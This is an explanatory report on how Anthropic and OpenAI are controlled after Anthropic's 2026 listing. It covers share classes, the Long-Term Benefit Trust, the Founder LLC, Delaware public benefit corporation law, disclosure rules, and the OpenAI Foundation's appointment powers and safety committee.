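# Does controlled ownership protect the missions of Anthropic and OpenAI, or entrench their leaders?

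## Shares, votes and disclosure: the background

Anthropic and OpenAI, the San Francisco companies behind the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT, sell shares to investors but keep control from them. The clearest case is Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for trading on Nasdaq from 19 November, and set aside up to 20% of them for small private investors. The public could own part of the company but not outvote its insiders, because one special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That share is held by the Founder LLC, a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. Defenders of such arrangements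 say they let a company with a dangerous technology put safety ahead of profit. Critics say they entrench leaders, who can be removed only by people who depend on them.

On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who has the power to say no when commercial interests conflict with the mission. The answer depends on company law.

### Votes, directors and share classes

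An ordinary share combines a claim on the company's money with a vote. Shareholders use the vote mainly to elect the board of directors, usually once a year, and to approve a few large steps such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. They do not run the business, and only the board can dismiss its chief executive, so investors who want a new one have to elect directors who will appoint one. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back in the job four days later.

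In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) define directors as accountable to investors if investors have the power to replace them. This definition is narrow, since it leaves out courts, regulators, employees and the press, but anyone with the company's documents can check whether it is met by looking up who elects each director.

A company can also split its shares into share classes, each with its own voting and financial rights. The best-known use is the dual-class structure, in which two or more classes have unequal votes per share, usually so that founders keep control with a small stake. If a founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each and the public owns 90 shares with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, and a claim to a tenth of the profits. Fried and Reiter recount that Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield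 used a dual-class structure to keep control of their ice cream company, Ben & Jerry's, after it went public in 1984.

A founder can lose this kind of control when the company issues new shares. If the company in the example issues 20 more ordinary shares to raise money, the founder will have 100 of 210 votes, which is no longer a majority. Anthropic's founders avoid this problem because, under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), their special share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares exist. That share gives no claim to money. OpenAI also separates control from financial ownership, but does so through board appointments. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds 26% of the equity in the business, OpenAI Group PBC, but appoints all of the company's directors.

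Unlike an ordinary founder-controlled firm, both companies have mission guardians, people appointed to put a company's mission ahead of profit, whom investors did not choose. At Anthropic these are the trustees, and at OpenAI they are the directors of the OpenAI Foundation. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company that took investors' money and then gave such people power to override investors in a sharp conflict, Ben & Jerry's under its later owner Unilever, so there is very little history to learn from.

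### What a public benefit corporation may do and must do

Both businesses are public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, the state where many large American companies incorporate. H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of an open law casebook, dates the legal form to August 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company and can pay dividends like any other.

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

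Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) who give up a large profit purely to protect people outside the company can answer that the law requires them to consider those people. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who did the same would invite a lawsuit from their shareholders.

But the statute assigns no weights to the three interests. Take a board that has to decide whether to release a powerful new model before the safety team is satisfied. If it delays and loses revenue, it has favored the public benefit. If it releases, it can argue that the revenue will pay for safety research and that customers gain from the product. Either choice could probably pass the test in section 365, which treats directors as having done their duty when three conditions hold:

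- They informed themselves before deciding.
- They had no disqualifying personal interest in the decision.
- The decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The last condition rules out only decisions that no sensible person could defend. Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, and owning the company's shares does not by itself give them a conflict of interest. If they have no such conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. A company can therefore exempt them from paying damages for that failure, because Delaware allows such exemptions for lesser breaches of duty.

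Section 367 limits who may sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. According to H2O, ordinary Delaware companies have no minimum holding for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. In this respect, suing is harder for a PBC's shareholders than for those of other companies.

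The two thresholds are far apart for companies of this size. Anthropic ended its first day of trading at $97.17 a share and a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two percent of that is about $35 billion. The $2 million alternative is about 20,600 shares, which a moderately rich person or a campaign group could buy. OpenAI has no listed shares, so the full 2% applies. It was seeking a $1.25 trillion valuation in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and 2% of that would be about $25 billion.

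Listing therefore made it far easier to sue Anthropic's directors, but no easier to win, because the lenient test in section 365 still applies. Only shareholders can sue under section 367, so someone harmed by an AI system would have to buy shares first. Most large shareholders would be more likely to complain about too little profit than about too little caution.

The reporting duty is also light. Section 366 requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it, and outside certification is optional.

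PBC law permits a company to put its mission first but does little to make it do so. In a PBC with one vote per share, profit-minded investors could elect directors who lawfully favor profit, while directors chosen by a safety-minded trust could lawfully favor the mission. Fried and Reiter find that whatever legal duties the guardians at Anthropic and OpenAI owe, those duties do not stop them from ranking the mission above profit. Because the law leaves the balance to the board, the dispute keeps returning to who picks the directors.

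### What private and listed companies must publish

A private company's shares do not trade on a public exchange. In the United States, such a company has no general duty to publish its accounts, its executives' pay or its cap table (the list of who owns its shares and how many each holds). A Delaware company's certificate of incorporation is public, but its bylaws, shareholder agreements and trust agreements can stay private. Large investors usually see much more than the public because they can demand information before they invest.

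Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. She was commenting on OpenAI's new structure, which looks strong on paper. Another example is Anthropic before its listing, when an investor override let a large majority of shareholders dismiss the mission guardians. This term is about as important as any in the arrangement, but in May 2026 Fried and Reiter wrote that the override's full details were still not public.

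To list its shares, a company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The form covers audited accounts, business risks, executive pay, the main shareholders and the rights of each share class. After listing, the company must publish annual and interim financial reports, announce major events promptly, and send shareholders information before they vote. Investors can sue over false statements in the registration statement, so the company has a reason to prepare it carefully.

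A company may first submit a draft registration statement confidentially. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done so, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, less than four weeks before trading began. A company can also adopt some of the practices of listed firms before it has to. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an April interview that the company already measured revenue the way a listed firm would have to report it. Careful measurement helps the company and its investors, but outsiders learn nothing from it unless the company publishes the figures.

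Disclosure rules exist to protect investors, so they are of limited use for judging whether a company is following a safety mission. A listed AI company must disclose a lawsuit or a loss that would matter to the share price. The rules do not generally require it to publish its safety tests, or internal arguments over whether to release a model, unless these are important to investors.

The rules do not give outside shareholders control either. Nasdaq defines a "controlled company" as one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. It lets such a firm skip some of its usual requirements, including a majority of independent directors. Anthropic classifies itself as a controlled company in its filings.

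### Control, ownership and secrecy

Insider control, limits on ownership and secrecy are separate issues, though people arguing about Anthropic and OpenAI often treat them as a single complaint about closed companies. Insider control concerns who can elect and remove directors. Limits on ownership concern who may hold shares, and include transfer limits, which stop a shareholder from selling or passing on shares without the company's consent. Secrecy concerns what the public can find out.

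A company can have concentrated voting control, privately held shares or limited disclosure without having the other two. Many listed technology companies have founders whom nobody can outvote, but anyone can buy their shares and they publish detailed accounts. A private company with a single share class may publish nothing, yet its investors can replace the whole board at the next meeting.

| In early December 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
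|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the Founder LLC has a majority of the votes for the other three | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them |
| Who can buy shares | Anyone, on Nasdaq | Investors whom the company admits |
| What the public can read | A registration statement, then regular reports | Mostly what the company chooses to publish |

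The distinction matters because an argument for one feature often does not support another. If investors would push an AI company to release models too early, that is a reason to deny them votes, but not to hide the accounts or the terms on which shareholders can dismiss the trustees. Similarly, evidence that secrecy concealed a bad decision does not show that outside shareholders would have made a better one.

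Share ownership, votes and disclosure affect one another. Where shares carry votes, a company that chooses its shareholders also chooses its voters. Federal law requires even a private company to start reporting once its shares have enough holders, so having few shareholders helps it keep its information private. Shareholders with real votes also need information to use them well. But the three can change in different directions. In Anthropic's listing, ownership opened and disclosure grew, while the company planned, as part of the same transaction, to issue the founders' special share immediately before the offering closed.

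### Where the two companies stand

Anthropic has become the first major AI lab to list its shares. Its offering raised about $81 billion, more than the previous record of about $75 billion, set by Elon Musk's SpaceX in June.

OpenAI is still private. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), dated 8 June, OpenAI said it had submitted a draft and was announcing this because it expected a leak. It had not settled on timing, and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". No public registration statement had followed by early December. Investors have put a total of more than $180 billion into the company, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026), so it has raised money as a private company on a scale that once required a stock exchange.

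Altman told *Fortune* in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026, and that with everything happening in AI safety it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". Difficulty raising money may also have played a part. By December OpenAI had cut the target for its current private round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, after investors showed less interest than it expected, and it had not completed even the smaller round. Kitson (2026) reported that backers were worried about the company's price, citing the *Financial Times*, in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. Both explanations could be true, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each one mattered. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

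## Who controls Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust controls four of Anthropic's board seats and the Founder LLC controls the other three, both through special shares that carry no claim on profits.

### The five share classes

Anthropic set out five classes of stock in its October registration statement. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, confirms the main voting terms from the final prospectus. In the table, the "general vote" covers matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of three directors.

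| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share; all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Full | No end date |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
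| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors; no general vote | None | No end date |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Lapses once fewer than three founders remain in the Founder LLC for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None | A holder loses it on joining a competitor |

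Anthropic's largest business partners hold Class N shares, which keep them out of the general vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but neither can vote for directors. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated pension fund, the fund would receive Class A shares and could vote them. The sale would not weaken the founders' control, because Class A holders share a fixed 49.9% of the vote.

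Business partners have other ways to apply pressure. Seven of them, including Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and five already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Google has agreed to provide up to another $10 billion if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Broadcom has committed up to $42 billion in notes to cover Anthropic's rent on chips, according to contracts examined in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner cautions that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic. But they could make a cautious decision expensive, for example if delaying a model reduced the revenue on which a payment depended.

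### How the trust came to elect a majority

Anthropic created the trust because it thought public benefit status was too weak on its own. In describing the trust, Anthropic explained that this status leaves directors directly accountable only to shareholders. Under the 2023 design, the trust would elect one director, then two, and finally a majority, so investors would give up control of the board in stages.

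The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in 2026, though outsiders had trouble working out when. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right in February to elect four directors under the charter that Anthropic used as a private company. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined the board that month, but Anthropic did not announce who had chosen him. On 14 April, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority.

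Kingston, a business ethics professor who reconstructed this sequence, first inferred that the trust must have chosen Liddell. Kingston later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, as a trust appointee. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) reached a simpler count by elimination. Common shareholders elected Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, and preferred shareholders elected Yasmin Razavi, which left four seats for the trust, including Liddell's. This count is probably correct because it matches the right that Zinner describes.

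The majority did not last long in practice. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, stepped down on 22 May, and the seat was still empty in early October. For more than four months, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. He could have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over delaying a model, for example. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

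### The trustees and the limits of their power

The trust has five positions, and four trustees were in office when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, gives their backgrounds:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
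- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment on 9 July.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who joined in October and belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

Anthropic's filing lists the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. AI safety looks like the least represented of these among the current trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

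Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, so they do not lose money if the company delays a product. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. They choose fellow trustees by majority vote, after giving advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic said he was selected "in consultation with Anthropic". He has since left.

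Daniela Amodei sits on the Nominating and Governance Committee, so the founders hear about a candidate early. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that job. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic used its exemption as a controlled company to put her there. Advance notice doesn't give the founders a veto, but critics object that outsiders have no part in choosing trustees.

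Until late October, it was unclear what powers the trust had beyond choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the trust could block important company decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its registration statement, which included the trust agreement as an exhibit. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic says in this filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors, and they also give advice.

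The trustees get warning of some major steps. Under the charter in force before the listing, loops found, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. If the trustees learned that Anthropic planned to hand a powerful model to another company, they could urge the directors to stop the transfer and could replace any trust-elected directors who refused, but nothing in these powers lets them forbid it themselves. The warning is useful only if it comes early enough for them to change the board.

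### The founders' share

The Founder LLC began with seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes. Each member, including Dario Amodei, has one vote in seven, so no single founder controls the Class F votes, unlike at companies where one founder can outvote everyone else.

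Class F's three seats would go to the two Amodeis and a third director not yet named by Anthropic, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of a Reuters report on a draft of the filing. The founders cannot use the share to elect or remove the trust's four directors.

A founder can lose membership of the Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving "cause" for removal. The limit on selling is loose. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in the controlling vote.

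The share lapses once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. That could take decades, and successors to the original seven may count toward the three. The draft that Reuters saw counted "co-founders or their successors", and in the October filing Anthropic described the seven as the LLC's initial members. If successors do count, the share could remain in force after all seven have retired.

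### What the founders own and how they vote

Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) gives a valuation that implies about 18 billion shares in all. Each founder therefore owns about 1.3% of Anthropic, worth roughly $20 billion at $83 a share. Together the seven founders own about 9.3%, worth about $139 billion.

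These stakes are unusually small for founders with this much control. Before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, and even that was one of the smallest for a founder-chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave each with about 48 million shares, and all seven together with about 1.9% of the company.

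The founders' total vote depends on the number of Class A shares, which has to be estimated. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the company as Class N shares, and Anthropic put another 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund, which it can use for donations or to support its mission in other ways. Subtracting these from 18 billion shares leaves about 12.1 billion. If all of those are Class A, the founders' 1.68 billion shares are about 13.9% of the class. Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, so these shares give the founders about 6.9% of it. Adding the 50.1% from Class F brings their total to about 57%.

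| | Before the pledged gifts | After giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Shares per founder | 240 million | 48 million |
| Value per founder at $83 a share | $19.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Seven founders' share of the company | 9.3% | 1.9% |
| General vote from their Class A shares | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| General vote including Class F | 57.0% | 51.5% |

These are estimates. Other partners also hold Class N shares, which would make the Class A total smaller and the founders' vote slightly larger. The founders' holdings have also changed a little since October. Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, and Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing the final prospectus, identifies the sellers as the seven co-founders. They sold about 1.4% of their holdings for almost $2 billion, at $83 a share.

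The right-hand column assumes that recipients of the founders' gifts vote independently, but they may not. Among the exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies under which Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares of two charities. If more recipients signed similar agreements, the founders could give away the money and keep some of the votes. The founders don't need them to keep their majority, because Class F alone provides it.

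Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering closed with 1.127 billion Class A shares sold. By the same estimate, the buyers together received about 6% of the company and less than 5% of the general vote.

### From an investor override to an employee vote

Until the listing, investors could terminate the trust through the investor override, as Fortune (2026) described in June. The override reportedly required 85% of the votes. It did not appear in the company's charter, so loops inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was then private.

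An account of the trust's design, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lists three ways to amend it:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent.

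The designers intended the power to act without the trustees as a failsafe to protect shareholders. They planned to raise the required supermajority as Anthropic's technology grew more powerful and the need for commitment increased, so investors would find it hardest to remove the trustees when the decisions were most important.

Before the listing, a sufficiently united group of investors could act against both the trustees and the founders if the founders held less than 15% of the votes. Outside investors can no longer do so through the general vote, because Class A shareholders now have at most 49.9% of it and cannot reach 85%, or even a majority, without the Founder LLC.

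The power to overrule the trust has passed to insiders. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders, who vote through Class F, can overrule the trust, but only if the employees join them. The employees vote through Class E, which covers only limited matters that Popular AI calls "specified protections". The trustees act by electing and removing directors, so overruling them would presumably mean reversing one of those choices or changing the trust's powers.

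The strength of this check on the founders depends on how independently employees would vote. Employees know more about the company's research than almost any shareholder, and they could refuse to support founders who wanted to remove cautious directors. But they work under the founders, and Anthropic pays them partly in stock. An employee who joins a competitor also loses the Class E vote, which excludes some of the people most likely to have fallen out with the leadership. Both groups have money at stake in Anthropic, while the trustees they could overrule do not.

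Under Delaware law, the board must normally approve an amendment to Anthropic's charter before shareholders vote on it. Directors elected by the trust hold a majority of board seats, and the Founder LLC holds a majority of the general vote, so either side can usually block an amendment the other wants. If the trustees and shareholders can still amend the trust agreement by consent, as in the 2023 design, the founders would also decide whether the shareholders consent.

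The Class T share has no end date. Under the charter before the listing, converting it into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. But Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone outside the trust acquires the share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, even if the new holder did not share the company's mission.

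### If the trustees want a new chief executive

If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was releasing models too quickly and should be replaced, they could not dismiss him themselves. They would first try to persuade the four directors they elected. Four votes are enough when all seven seats are filled, so those directors could replace him even if the Amodeis and the third founder-elected director objected.

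But directors have their own legal duties and don't have to vote as the trustees wish. Some of the four might think that dismissing him would damage both the company and its mission. The trustees would then have to replace those directors with people who supported the dismissal, which would take time and make the dispute public.

The trustees' control over the four seats is also incomplete. Zinner reports that filling one of the four requires an additional approval, so the trustees can fill only three on their own, one short of a majority on the seven-member board. If the holder of the fourth seat sided with the founders and the trustees could not get a replacement approved, an attempt to dismiss him would fail by four votes to three. If a seat were vacant and the six directors split evenly, the motion would lack a majority, and he would keep the job even if his conflict of interest stopped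 him from breaking the tie.

The founders could respond by asking the employees to help them overrule the trust. If they succeeded before the board voted, that could save his job. If he had already been dismissed, it might let the founders change the board and bring him back.

Even if the board dismissed him, he would keep considerable power. The founders could keep electing him as a director. He might also keep his place in the Founder LLC, since the grounds for removal that Reuters reported include quitting and "cause" but not dismissal without cause. His successor would then report to a board that included him, and would need the votes of his co-founders for anything that required shareholder approval.

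### If every public shareholder opposes the founders

If the founders nominated a director whom every other Class A shareholder rejected, the nominee would win by about 57% to 43%. The Founder LLC would cast 50.1% of the vote for the nominee, and the founders would add about 6.9% from their own shares. After the founders have given away 80% of their shares, the result would be about 51.5% to 48.5%. If they owned no Class A shares, they would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

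The same arithmetic applies to a shareholder proposal on executive pay or safety reporting. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a shareholder vote. Amazon and Google could not give the opposition enough votes to win, even by selling their Class N shares to investors who support it.

A bidder could not take over Anthropic without the founders' support, because even buying every Class A share on the market would not give it a majority of the general vote. A merger would normally also need approval from the board, where the trust's directors could reject it even if the founders wanted to sell.

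Unhappy shareholders could sell their shares, and a falling price would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and working there less attractive. They could also try to persuade the trustees, who elect most of the board and can listen to shareholders without the founders' permission, but neither option would give shareholders a vote that binds the founders.

### If the founders split

The founders can keep control even when they disagree. If four of them support a proposal and three oppose it, the four direct all of the Class F votes. Together with their own shares, this gives them about 54% of the general vote, enough to win even if the other three side with every public shareholder. After the pledged gifts, the four would own about 1.1% of the company and could still decide the general vote.

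If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A candidate with 60% of the Class A votes would also get 60% of the Class F votes, and would win with 60% overall. Seven founders who all vote yes or no cannot tie, but they could deadlock if one abstained or had left, or if they divided among several candidates.

In that case, with one founder gone and the other six split three against three, the founders' shares would roughly cancel out. The public shareholders, who hold the remaining Class A shares (almost nine-tenths of the class), would probably decide the result. This gives the founders a reason to compromise before a vote, though a faction that expected the public shareholders' support might prefer a deadlock. The vote would not affect the trust's four seats.

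As founders leave the Founder LLC, a majority takes fewer people. Three can direct its votes when five remain, and two can when three remain. If membership falls below three and nobody restores it within 90 days, the Class F share lapses and Class A shareholders have the whole general vote.

They would still not control the board, because the trust would continue to elect a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The board would also have three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to KSL, so shareholders might need several annual meetings to replace even the directors they elect.

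## Who controls OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the business that makes ChatGPT. Shareholders do not elect the Foundation's eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the board of the business. OpenAI adopted this arrangement after it tried and failed to end nonprofit control.

### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board ran the subsidiary, and used that authority to dismiss Altman in 2023. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, someone who invested $1 million could receive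 at most $100 million.

Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates, pointed out in a May 2025 letter that the subsidiary's operating agreement required its managers to put the mission above all else. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its nonprofit from its business. A new public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have done charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned shares in the business but had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

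The plan had to satisfy two state attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review that October, after news of OpenAI's intentions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

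On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office says the two attorneys general prompted the reversal. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, was less specific, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of discussions with the two offices. OpenAI may also have wanted to guard against a takeover by Elon Musk. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit for that purpose.

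Under the May version, the directors of the business could still have balanced the mission against profit. The final terms, which took effect on 28 October 2025, removed that freedom only for safety and security decisions. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
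| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Direct management | None beyond its shares | Appoints all directors; can veto safety decisions and some major steps |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The business | The business, subject to those powers |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |

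Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring and still considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. But it calls the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, and counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general won. One concerns the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. The business has adopted these principles, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the business.

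### The Foundation's votes and vetoes

The Foundation's power over the board of the business comes from its Class N common stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the directors of the business for as long as it holds this stock, and it can also remove them. The Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the stock.

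Shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote of the shareholders. But they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation would appoint the replacements, and could do so immediately.

Removing even three directors would be difficult. The Foundation's ordinary shares appear to count in the vote, and at the restructuring it held 26% of the equity. If it opposed a removal and every share voted, the other investors would need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds. Microsoft, with 27%, could block the removal by siding with the Foundation.

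So investors can put pressure on individual directors but cannot take over the board. *Not For Private Gain* still objects to the rule, because investors could use it against directors they consider too attached to the mission.

The business also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its stated public benefit, which is the mission;
- agree to a merger or similar deal that counts as a liquidation, or sell material assets;
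- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- issue more Class N stock, or create most kinds of new stock with votes for directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N stock for harm.

These vetoes stop the business from diluting the Foundation's control without its consent, or from rewriting the governing documents to remove that control. The attorneys general serve as a check on the Foundation giving its consent.

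### Safety decisions and the power to halt a release

On most questions, the directors of OpenAI Group do the same loose balancing as those of any other PBC. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest".

In the earlier example of a board deciding whether to release a powerful model before its safety team is satisfied, Anthropic's directors may lawfully weigh the shareholders' lost revenue against the danger, while OpenAI's directors may not count that loss at all. OpenAI's directors could still argue that revenue serves the mission by paying for safety research, and an outsider would struggle to prove that they had the share price in mind. The clause stops directors from openly trading safety for profit, but probably not from making the same trade if they justify it as serving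 the mission.

The clause's reach is also uncertain. OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions it treats as matters of safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not explicitly covering areas such as lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. The clause refers directors to the mission, so the mission's wording matters. Critics noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried, interviewed by Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, thought the change was not very consequential because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

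Besides relying on the directors of the business, the Foundation has its own Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

Stokel-Walker describes OpenAI's usual process for releasing a model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision.

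In its agreement with California, OpenAI promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the safety and security actions of the business. OpenAI has published neither the contract that creates this right nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether every major release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee intervenes. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice and that its requests for more information had held up others.

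The committee may not have enough help. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business, though the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

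The Foundation could get the committee more staff if it wanted to. The business must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. If the committee lacks staff, it is most likely because the Foundation has not insisted on them.

### Who owns the business

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion.

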